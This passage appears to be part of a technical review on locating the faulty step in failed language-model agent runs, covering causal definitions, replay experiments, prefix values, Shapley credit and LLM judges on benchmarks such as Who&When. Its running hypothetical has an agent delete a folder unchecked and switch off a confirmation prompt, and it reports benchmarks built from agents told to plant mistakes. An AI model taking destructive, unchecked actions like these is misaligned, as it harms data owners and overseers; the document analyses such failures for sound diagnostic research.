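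In the server example without the queued command, suppose that before the deletion the agent believes there is a 5% chance that the folder is in use and has no backup. Its blame is then 0.05. If the standard requires it to inspect a folder and look for a backup before deleting anything, its blame depends instead on what it would have believed after those checks, and rises to nearly 1. Whether step 3 was an honest error also depends on what the agent should have believed. If the old date was at the top of the listing, the agent should have noticed it, so the error was not an honest one.

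### Omissions and the role of norms

The missing backup check is an omission, and the but-for test counts far too many omissions as causes. The agent also didn't open any of the files in the folder, the team that owned the folder didn't back it up, and no administrator locked it. Any one of these actions would probably have saved the data.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) describes a similar dispute over a neighbour who doesn't water a homeowner's flowers during hot weather. Some philosophers, including Helen Beebee and Michael Moore, deny that omissions are causes. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count them as genuine causes, although this seems to implicate every other neighbour too. Others give omissions a secondary status. Sarah McGrath argues that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Her view suits a teacher of prohibitions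 best, because it lets the teacher blame an agent whose job included checking for a backup without blaming everyone else who could have prevented the loss.

Halpern and Hitchcock build such expectations into the definition of causation by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) had already proposed adding assumptions about what normally happens. To show that an event was a cause under Halpern and Hitchcock's definition, one has to describe a situation, called a **witness**, in which the event is different and the outcome doesn't occur. The witness must be at least as normal as what actually happened. When several events qualify as causes, the one with the most normal witness ranks highest.

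For the deleted folder, the witness for the misreading is an agent that reads a current listing but still skips its backup checks. The witness for the missing check is an agent that misreads the listing but checks for a backup. If an honest misreading is more normal than breaking a rule about backups, the second witness is more normal, so the missing check ranks above the misreading as a cause.

People seem to reason this way. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and she later has none left to write down a message. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. Participants rated the claim that each person caused the problem on a scale from -3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and -1.2 for the assistant, although the outcome depended equally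 on both. Sytsma and colleagues repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When both were allowed to take pens, the assistant's rating rose to 3.53. The assistant had done nothing different, so people were evidently comparing the two actions. A labeller's verdict on one step may likewise depend on how bad the other steps look.

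One objection is that causation should be a matter of fact, whereas norms differ between people and institutions. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that nobody has a right to single one out. Lewis called singling one out invidious. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the equations, which describe what would happen if something changed, remain objective. They regard saying what caused a particular outcome as a more specialised judgement, made afterwards and often to assign responsibility. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they accept that this judgement is partly subjective. That is a fair answer for a teacher, who has a standard in mind and wants the verdict to reflect it. But two annotators with different standards will still reach different verdicts, even when they agree about everything that happened.

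"Normal" is also ambiguous. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) notes that the ranking is meant to cover both what usually happens and what ought to happen. If an agent skips the backup check in nine runs out of ten and rarely misreads a listing, the misreading is more unusual even though the skipped check is what's forbidden. The two senses rank these steps in opposite order, and only the second is useful for teaching a prohibition.

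A more serious problem is circularity. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that one must know the relevant norms before judging causes, so a norm such as "don't cause problems" cannot help. The teacher can use a rule about backups to find the fault, but that rule is often what the learner is trying to learn. The learner can then use norms to locate the fault only if it already knows some from elsewhere.

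### Agents that react to what happened before

The queued command at step 8 would have run regardless, but agents more often choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this situation with several agents acting in sequence, each with only partial information. In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second.

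The victim survives only if the assassin poisons the water at neither the first opportunity nor the second. Under a but-for test on sets of actions, the poisoning and the later decision to do nothing are therefore a joint cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this odd, since the assassin made that decision only because the water was already poisoned. If an agent that sees the folder still present at step 8 would try again to delete it, the same test would include the harmless step 8 in the cause.

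The definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would have to change for the outcome to be different. It then compares what each agent knew when it acted in the actual run with what it would have known in the imagined one. Actions taken on the same information in both runs belong to the cause, and the others become conditions that someone has to assume to see its effect. This leaves the first poisoning, or the deletion at step 7, as the only cause.

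Halpern's definition gives the same answer there, but the two definitions disagree about another case. A bodyguard may put an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoning of the wine fixed, the victim would have lived had the antidote gone into the wine, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause under Halpern's definition. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this because the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome. Poisoning the wine is already a cause by itself, so their definition doesn't allow it to be held fixed when testing for another cause. Ranking situations by normality doesn't repair Halpern's definition here, because the ranking that Triantafyllou and colleagues consider natural leaves no cause.

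They also change how to calculate responsibility. In their setting, the Chockler-Halpern method divides the number of an agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the background conditions. An assassin who would have tried again therefore gets 1/2, while one who would have tried only once gets 1. The revised formula leaves an agent's own background actions out of the total, so both assassins get 1.

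Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which agents followed simple fixed strategies. They used five deck sizes and, for each, 50 games that the agents failed to win. In the six-round games, the two agents played 12 cards in total. In at least half of these games, Halpern's definition assigned two or more of the 12 actions to a cause even though the agent would have been acting on different information, and the but-for test did so for three or more. Correcting this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method of calculation. These are errors only if one accepts the authors' principle about information, but they show that the choice of definition matters in practice.

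Under their definition, even a five-round game that ended in a 0-0 draw had 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and conditions. A record of dozens of steps may well contain more causes than anyone could usefully mark.

The calculations assumed complete knowledge of the agents' strategies and of every chance event, and the researchers searched every alternative. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) replaced this exhaustive search with one that approximates the answer using limited computation. They found that when the record doesn't reveal enough about the chance events, even unlimited computation may not give a good approximation. Language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random, so there are often several things one might have done at step 8, each with its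 own probability.

### Which step should be marked?

Three practical rules assign the fault for the deleted folder to different steps. The first picks the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. This is the misreading at step 3, if correcting any earlier step would have made no difference. The second picks the step after which the chance of success falls most, and people can estimate that chance by running the agent repeatedly from each point. The third picks the first step that violates a norm.

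A drawback of the largest-loss rule is that the more ingrained a bad habit is, the less blame it receives, because the chance of success is already lower before the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent misreads a listing at step 3 in 10% of runs and then deletes the wrong folder at step 7 unless it checks for a backup. If it skips the check half the time, its chance of success is 95% before step 3, 50% after the misreading and 0 after the unchecked deletion. The misreading lowers the chance by 45 percentage points and the deletion by 50, so the rule marks step 7. If the agent skips the check 95% of the time, the misreading lowers the chance from 90.5% to 5%, and the deletion lowers it by only the last five points. The rule marks step 3 instead of step 7 once the agent skips the check more than about 53% of the time.

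The table shows which step each rule marks, assuming that the only relevant norm is to check for a backup before deleting.

| Situation | Earliest correctable step | Largest loss of success chance | First violation of a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the check half the time | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Agent nearly always skips the check | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Agent always queues a second deletion of the same folder | 3 | 3 | 7 |
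| Agent reads correctly and deletes an abandoned folder unchecked | none | none | 7 |

For debugging, the earliest correctable step is usually the best choice. An operator who gives the agent current listings prevents this failure and the wasted work that followed, without having to decide whether the agent behaved badly. If the failure recurs in different forms, the step with the largest loss may be more informative, since it shows where a change would help most often, given how the agent currently behaves.

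The earliest step is a poor choice for teaching a prohibition. Marking step 3 teaches no rule about backups, and the agent cannot follow "never rely on an outdated listing" when it doesn't know the listing is outdated. The misreading also did harm only because there was no backup and the agent didn't look for one. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an 1877 court case, *Regina v. Faulkner*, in which a match negligently lit on a ship ignited some rum. The ship burned, the insurer suffered a heavy loss, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The court did not accept the match as a cause of his death. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, a cause is weaker the more unusual conditions it needs to have its effect, however many links the chain has. A rule about backups protects data whether the listing is wrong, the agent misunderstands a request, or it mistypes a name.

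A teacher should therefore mark the violation, but should also check that it contributed to the failure. If the agent had broken a rule about file names at step 2, the first-violation rule would mark that step, and the learner would conclude that a badly named file had destroyed the folder. Halpern's conditions would exclude that step, because correcting the name would not have saved the folder, whatever else is held fixed. But the causal check applies only to failures. When an unchecked deletion happens to do no harm, the teacher can identify the fault only by comparing what the agent did with the norm. If nobody has written that norm down, the teacher has to state it before anyone can label the step consistently.

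## Testing a suspected step by replaying the run

Definitions of cause depend on what would have happened if a step had gone differently. After most accidents people can only argue about this, but with an agent they can often test it. A **replay** restores the state before a step, changes or repeats that step, and lets the agent continue.

### The procedure and its control

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, set out the procedure as follows:

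1. Restore the environment and the agent's record of the run to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Carry out a replacement action and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent, with the same settings, continue to the end without help. Do this several times, because language models choose their words partly at random.
4. Return to the same point, carry out the original action instead, and let the agent continue the same number of times.
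5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

effect of the replacement = success rate after the replacement - success rate after the original action

Suppose again that the server agent misreads its listing in 10% of runs and, after a misreading, skips the backup check half the time. If it checks and finds no backup, it leaves the folder alone.

| Step | Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Effect |
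|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ranks folders by age instead of size | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 3 | reads a current listing | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 7 | looks for a backup | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

In the control, the agent continues from the original step 2 and succeeds 95% of the time, so changing that step achieved nothing. The run failed because of later decisions, and any replay from step 2 lets the agent make those decisions again. Without the control, all three replacements would look like excellent repairs.

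Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this problem differently, letting the agent choose the suspected action again rather than dictating a replacement. In this example, choosing again at step 2 also "rescues" the run 95% of the time, so Shah blames the latest step where choosing again still measurably improves the outcome. That is step 7, where half of the new choices save the folder.

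Real agents recover by themselves often enough for the control to matter. When Canale and Soulis picked random steps from failed runs and repeated the original actions, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of agent system and task set, at steps where a judge had found local errors. The share of failures rescued by repeating the original step ranged from 1.0% for one system on exam questions to 42.1% for another on arithmetic problems. Correcting the step rescued 47.2% and 49.4% in those two cases. The correction therefore added 46 points in the first case and 7 in the second, and the 7 could be chance.

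The risk is greater for methods that count any success as proof. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. If an agent has a 27.7% chance of recovering regardless of what is changed, five proposals will produce at least one success 80% of the time.

Rerunning the whole task is an even weaker test, because everything before the suspected step changes too. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed web tasks from the start, and the same failure recurred in only 67.97% of the reruns. At most 6.90% of the failed tasks succeeded within three attempts, so most of the reruns that did not repeat the original failure must have failed in some other way.

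### Sixty-two failures in a simulated office

Canale and Soulis tested how well language models can choose the step and the replacement. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock counts. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, so no judge has to decide whether a run succeeded.

The researchers kept a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and recovered in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps. The average recovery rate was 3.5% from that first irreversible action and 27.7% from random steps. The higher rate probably reflects steps earlier in the run, when the agent could still come across a document it had overlooked.

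Each of 13 models was told that the run had failed, but not why. It read the full record and named one step and one replacement action. The models could not send the agent any advice. The best, Grok 4.7, had an effect of +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest effect was +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

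In the case where the models' answers differed most, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It finished in 44 steps, and the only problem the checking program reported was a missing or incomplete e-mail to the customer.

| Models | Step | Replacement | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43 | a new e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
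| 2 | 43 | a new e-mail | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 2 | 34 | open a certain order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 1 | 34 | open a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 1 | 42 | refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | -60 |

The change at step 42 made things worse because it issued a wrong refund that the agent could not take back. Five continuations are also very few for diagnosing a single run. If a replacement makes no difference and three of the ten continuations succeed, there is a one-in-twelve chance that all three are among the five with the replacement. Averaging over 62 failures removes much of this noise from a model's score, but explaining one particular failure takes more continuations.

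### Following the chance of success through a run

Testing one suspect requires a suspect. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead measure how the chance of success changes over the whole run. The **prefix value** V(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the situation after step t with the steps it has left. The drop at step t is V(t-1) - V(t). Adding up the drops cancels all the intermediate values:

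sum of all drops = V(0) - V(n)

Here n is the last step. A failed run ends with V(n) = 0, so the drops add up to the chance of success that the agent had at the start. Take two failed runs on a task that the agent completes 60% of the time:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden failure | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual failure | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |

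In the sudden failure, step 3 accounts for 0.45 of the 0.60 lost, or 75%. In the gradual failure, the largest drop is 0.20 at step 4, a third of the loss. The agent partly recovers at step 3, which counts as a drop of -0.05. Shen and colleagues call a failure a **cliff** if one drop makes up at least half of the decline on a smoothed curve, and **erosion** otherwise. They call the step with the largest drop decisive, which is a different criterion from picking the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run.

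The drop compares the actual step with what this agent usually does at that point, which is why the largest-loss rule understates ingrained mistakes. Replacing the step shows how much better the run goes with a better step, so in the server run, checking for a backup at step 7 gains 100 points no matter how often the agent normally skips the check.

### Judges' labels and measured drops

Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. The agent succeeded in 68% of these runs. The researchers studied 47 failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times out of eight. They excluded the other tasks because the agent nearly always solved them or nearly always failed.

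For each run, they started with eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then narrowed down where the chance of success dropped most and added continuations around those steps. They also located the **point of no return**, the earliest step after which they could be reasonably confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. This took an average of 331 continuations per run, or 15,576 in all. Someone who only wanted to fix the bug could have made fresh attempts instead, using a small fraction of that number.

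Only 17 of the failures were cliffs, and the other 30 were erosion. The largest drop in success rate typically came early, 28% of the way through the run, and usually at a step where the agent was only reading or searching. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent ran a harmless file search because it had decided that the bug was in a different part of the program, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis, and a fourth marked step 49, a test that passed.

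The four judges, all recent OpenAI models, marked 162 steps as the first mistake and found no mistake on 26 other occasions. Only 7 of the 162 labels matched the decisive step or fell within the short interval to which the measurements had narrowed it. At 107 of the labelled steps (66%), the measured chance of success did not fall. With a second, weaker agent, there was no drop at 63% of the labelled steps that the researchers tested.

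The labels clearly miss most of the large losses, but these figures don't show that two thirds of the labels mark harmless steps. The measurements around most labels use 16 continuations on each side, so they would miss a true fall from 0.3 to 0.2 about a third of the time. The location of the decisive step is also uncertain. When the researchers simulated their own procedure, without the extra tests at the judges' labels, it found the largest drop exactly in only 28% of trials and came within three steps in 47%. And a judge who marks an ingrained mistake may be right even though nothing drops there. The stronger evidence against the judges is that only 4 of the 95 distinct steps they marked showed a drop of 0.2 or more, since a fall that large would seldom go unnoticed.

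Shen and colleagues asked whether an operator could use the curves to decide when to abandon a run and start over. They marked the first point where starting over with only the remaining steps was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Restarting there would raise expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at a judge's label would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because some judges found mistakes in most of the successful runs they read. This calculation favours the curves because it assumes that an operator using them never abandons a run that would have succeeded. Restarting did help on failing runs, though. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, against 26% for continuing.

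### Steps that do harm only together

The folder's deletion required both a misread listing and a missing backup check. Shah divides the blame in such cases by **Shapley credit**, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. The method starts with the agent free to make every choice afresh, then sets the steps, one at a time, to what they were in the failed run. Each step's share of the blame is the increase in the chance of failure when that step is set, averaged over all possible orders.

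For the server run, the answer depends on how much of step 7 the replay keeps. Repeating the exact command destroys the folder even if the agent has read a current listing. The replay could instead only make the agent skip the check again and let it choose the folder.

| Fixed as in the failed run | Chance of failure, exact command fixed | Chance of failure, only the omission fixed |
|---|---|---|
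| Neither step | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step 7 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both steps | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit of step 3** | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| **Credit of step 7** | 0.725 | 0.275 |

In the last column, fixing step 3 first adds 0.45 and step 7 then adds 0.50. In the reverse order, step 7 adds 0.05 and step 3 adds 0.90. The averages are 0.675 for step 3 and 0.275 for step 7, which add up to 0.95, the whole increase in the chance of failure.

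Testing each step separately gives the wrong total. If the other step stays as it was, the two effects are 0.90 and 0.50, which add up to 1.40. If the agent chooses the other step again, they are 0.45 and 0.05, which add up to only 0.50. The drops in prefix value add up to the correct total, but they use only the chronological order.

Shah has validated the method only on artificial models. One of them fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The correct credit is 0.455 for each, and the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for an irrelevant third step. A 12-step run has 4,096 combinations of fixed steps, so longer runs require random sampling of the orders. The server example also shows that fixing one feature of a step instead of the whole action can reverse the result. If one fixes only the omission, Shapley credit also understates ingrained mistakes, and an agent that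 skips the check 95% of the time gets less than 0.03 for skipping it.

### Can the replay be trusted?

A replay is evidence about the original run only if it returns to the original situation. Canale and Soulis repeat every earlier action in their simulated office and check that each result matches the record exactly. Shen and colleagues do much the same with real software, but they ignore differences such as timestamps and discard a run at the first mismatch. They could reproduce 70 of 94 runs (74%). Discarding the rest is sensible, but it restricts the conclusions to runs that are easy to reproduce.

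A replay can differ from the original run even when the files match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested replays in an environment whose tools failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They started several copies from each of 24 saved states. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

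The saved state didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy began the sequence from the start, whereas the original run was already partway through it. Restoring the position removed all the differences. Comparing the copies would never have revealed the fault, and neither would the final grades, which were the same throughout. The fault matters most for claims about exactly what would have happened in this run. If only success rates are needed, different random draws are acceptable, provided they come from the same distribution.

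A control cancels some of these errors because both sets of continuations start from the same restored state, but it can't cancel all of them. For example, if the restored server has a backup that the original lacked, repeating the original deletion does no lasting damage, so the replay won't show that it was a mistake. More generally, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging more replays reduces noise but usually can't remove a systematic shift.

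The agent's own conditions have to match too, including how many steps it has left. In Shen and colleagues' study, 31% of continuations failed because they ran out of steps. When the researchers restored the agent's full step allowance on ten runs, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of them.

Replaying successful runs is a useful check. For one system that Huang and colleagues tested on web research, repeating the original step in a successful run led to success again only 36.7% of the time. Either that system succeeds largely by luck or the replay did not recreate the original conditions, and we can't tell which from this figure alone.

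### When nobody can restore the world

Many real environments have no saved state from which to replay a run. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, name hidden state, irreversible operations and external services that change as the main obstacles, and a text record of the run cannot overcome them.

Luan and colleagues rebuild the run from a detailed log. They restart the system and intercept every request it makes to a language model or a tool. If a request matches the log, the system receives the recorded answer. If it doesn't, the replay stops. From the suspected step onward, the system calls the real models and tools. This method reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of cases, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. The replay recreates what the agent saw before the step but not the environment it acts on afterwards, so somebody still has to reset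 or imitate it. For the deleted folder, an operator could replay the first six steps from the log and let the agent continue on a test server with a similar folder and no backup.

Replay is also unreliable for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that small differences in timing can put the replayed actions out of sync with the recording. The researchers tried each replay up to three times and excluded the cases that still failed.

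If the only record is a conversation, one can replay the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced one of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", sent the recorded user messages again and had the model generate new later replies. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received the same instructions all at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one such edit improved the result. They tried about six edits per conversation, so some of the improvements may be luck. The replay also keeps the user's messages fixed, though a real user would have reacted to the new replies.

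### Why a repair is not yet a prohibition

A successful replay shows that a different action would have helped, but a teacher needs to know more than that. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. The run succeeds if the agent is made either to read the policy or to issue the right amount. Their method accepts either correction, because an operator mainly wants one that works. In the late-delivery case, opening an order at step 34 helped in three of five continuations, even though only the e-mail was wrong at the end.

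The choice of step is especially arbitrary when the agent failed by omitting an action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looks for the earliest change to a database after which even the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Most of the failures it examined had no such change, because the agent had left something undone. Inserting the missing action at any one of many steps could rescue the run.

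Even at the right step, a replacement usually changes several features at once. At step 7, the agent deleted a whole folder, did not check for a backup and turned off the confirmation prompt. Deleting one old log file instead would also have saved the data, but a learner might conclude from this that it should never delete folders. Changing one feature at a time can separate their effects. If the agent keeps the prompt on, confirms the deletion and still loses the folder, turning off the prompt did not cause the harm. If it deletes the files one by one and loses them all, the size of the deletion did not cause the harm either. These replays produce, by experiment, the kind of near miss Winston wanted.

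When an unchecked deletion happens to do no harm, replaying the run shows an effect of zero, so the teacher still has to judge that step by the norm.

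## Finding the faulty step by reading the record

Replays need many continuations and a restorable environment, so people usually start by giving a failed run's record to a judge. Shen and colleagues found that judges seldom mark the steps where the measured chance of success falls most. A judge's answer can still narrow the search, as long as you know how often the judge is right and how researchers defined a right answer when they measured this.

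### Three ways to ask a judge

In the whole-run procedure, the judge reads the entire record and names the mistaken step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads the record as it grows and stops at the first step it considers mistaken. In a binary search, it decides which half of the record contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step remains. For the 12-step server run, the whole-run procedure takes one question, the step-by-step procedure up to twelve, and the binary search at most four.

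A judge that reads the whole run has the outcome to go on, so it can tell that the deletion at step 7 mattered and the restart at step 10 didn't. But it has to pick one step out of a long text. A step-by-step judge can concentrate on a single action, but it decides before the consequences appear, and one false alarm ends the search. If it wrongly objects to 5% of harmless steps, it has an 8% chance of reaching a fault at step 50. Binary search needs few questions but can't recover from a wrong answer. A run of 128 steps takes seven questions, and a judge that answers each correctly 90% of the time finds the right step in 48% of cases.

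### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed these procedures in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and tested them on Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by teams of language-model agents on research questions. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 runs of at most ten steps. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, produced the other 58, which range from 5 to 130 steps. The correct answer for each failure is the decisive step, meaning the earliest correctable one. Three experts identified it by reading and discussing the records, without replaying the runs. They spent 84 hours and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

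The main judge in 2025 was GPT-4o. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the judge named the labelled step. The GPT-4o ranges cover results with and without giving the judge the correct answer to the task, and the other ranges cover the three newer models.

| Procedure | GPT-4o, short runs | GPT-4o, long runs | 2026 models, all runs | 2026 models, within three steps |
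|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 12.5–13.5 | 3.5–5.3 | 14.7–17.9 | 60.9–72.8 |
| Step by step | 15.3–25.5 | 7.0–8.8 | 22.3–27.2 | 59.2–60.9 |
| Binary search | 16.6–24.0 | 6.9 | 31.5–37.5 | 60.9–64.7 |

In 2025, the whole-run judge was hardly better than chance at naming the step. Chance is about 4% on the long runs. Zhang and colleagues put chance at 19% on the short runs, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, measured 12% on the same 126 runs, as expected for runs of about nine steps. The whole-run judge was the best of the three procedures at naming the responsible agent, with 51% to 55% correct, compared with 26% to 35% for step-by-step judging. It also used the fewest tokens (word fragments), 17,000 per long run compared with 88,000 for step-by-step judging. On runs of more than 90 steps, the accuracy of all three procedures fell to nearly zero.

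With the newer models, binary search found the exact step most often. The whole-run judges were still less accurate at this, but 46% to 47% of their answers were within one step of the label, and with two of the three models they came within three steps most often. So someone who plans to read the neighbouring steps anyway loses little by asking about the whole run at once.

### Current models, and what their answers leave out

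*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for stronger models. The best on short runs, GPT-5.6 Terra, named the labelled step in 52.4% of them (33 of 63), and the best on long runs, Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 39.3% (11 of 28). With so few long runs, the 95% interval for the second figure extends from about 24% to 58%, and the ranking of the leading models remains uncertain. *CatchBench* supports the short-run figure. On all 126 short runs, GPT-5.5 scored 45.2%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests.

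Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models that name the wrong step as faulty still represent the right one internally. They took a model's activations at the end of each step and trained a **linear probe**, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of those activations, to distinguish steps labelled faulty from the others. The probe's prediction for a new run is the step with the highest score. They did this with seven small open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

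| Method, same seven models | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three ways of prompting | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

**Grafting** changes the model's own answer using attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text a model draws on. Some heads usually attend most to the labelled step. The researchers took a vote among these heads to choose a step, then strengthened that step's number in the heads that contribute most to the answer. Grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both sets of runs.

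The evidence is too weak to establish Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the models know the faulty step but don't say it. The researchers used the same labelled steps to train the probe and to select the attention heads, whereas the prompted model had to infer what the annotators meant by a decisive mistake. The probe could therefore have succeeded partly by learning the annotators' habits. The comparison didn't include a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the words and position of each step, which would have shown how much the internal activations add. It also covered only small models, and the best larger model outperformed every probe when simply asked for the answer.

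### A rule that reads nothing

Judges can also score high without finding the fault. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* examines agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. In three of its sets of failed runs, a rule that always picks the last step as the faulty one was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

This is because of how the failures were labeled. Replay could verify a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing, and by convention the label marks where it gave up, usually at the end. On the failures with a verified step, the last-step rule was barely better than chance. The convention also explains why some models seemed to judge poorly. One model matched the labels in 41% of a set of airline runs, but in 85% after the researchers told it that giving up counts as the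 decisive step.

The share of verifiable failures depends heavily on the agent and the task. It was 0% for one airline agent and 87% for an agent giving telephone support, so nobody should transfer the 11% to other systems. The researchers propose a correction that needs only the published labels and the judge's answers:

1. Score three rules on every run: always name the first step, always the middle one, always the last one. Also average 1/n over the runs, where n is the length of the run, to get the accuracy of random guessing.
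2. Choose the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Average this over many random splits.
3. Subtract the result from the judge's accuracy to get the **positional lift**. Resample the runs to obtain an interval for it, and test the difference between judge and rule run by run.
4. When comparing several judges or collections, correct for the number of tests and credit only a lift that remains positive.

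For example, suppose that two judges each read a different collection of 100 failed runs, and that the best rule is the same in every random half:

| Collection | First step right | Middle right | Last right | Judge right | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 8 | 30 | +18 |

The judge of collection A has the higher score, but the evidence that it read the record is weaker. Suppose it alone is right on 25 runs, the last-step rule alone on 20, and both on another 20. If the judge and the rule were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 20 would occur more than half the time. On collection B, suppose the judge alone is right on 24 runs, the first-step rule alone on 6, and both on another 6. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 700 times.

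On Who&When, the best rule for short runs is to pick the first step as the faulty one, which is correct in 16% of them. The best rule for long runs is to pick the last step, which is correct in 12% of them, a higher rate than GPT-4o achieved with any of the three procedures. The leading 2026 models clearly beat both rules.

### Faults that the wording gives away

There are shortcuts besides position. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, needs no annotators because it instructs an agent to make a mistake at a chosen step and then lets the run continue. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the same three models, judging whole runs, identified the faulty step in 68% to 72% of text runs, compared with 15% to 18% on Who&When.

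Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested how much of such a score requires comparing steps. They trained a classifier on word frequencies and showed it the agent's reasoning at one step at a time, without the task or the rest of the run. It found the planted mistake in all 311 runs of a text-game agent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another agent. GPT-4.1, which read the full record, found 59% of the mistakes in the text game. The planted reasoning may state the mistake so plainly that no comparison is needed, or it may carry traces of the instruction that produced it. Xu and Gao's tests can't separate these explanations.

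The text-game runs had a second giveaway. The agent's reasoning almost always stopped at the planted mistake, so the last step with any reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Two open models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the mistake where it was. The smaller model's score fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36, while untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9. The trained judges had made a misattribution too, because their examples fitted both "the step with the mistake" and "the last step with reasoning". The smaller model had relied almost entirely on the second.

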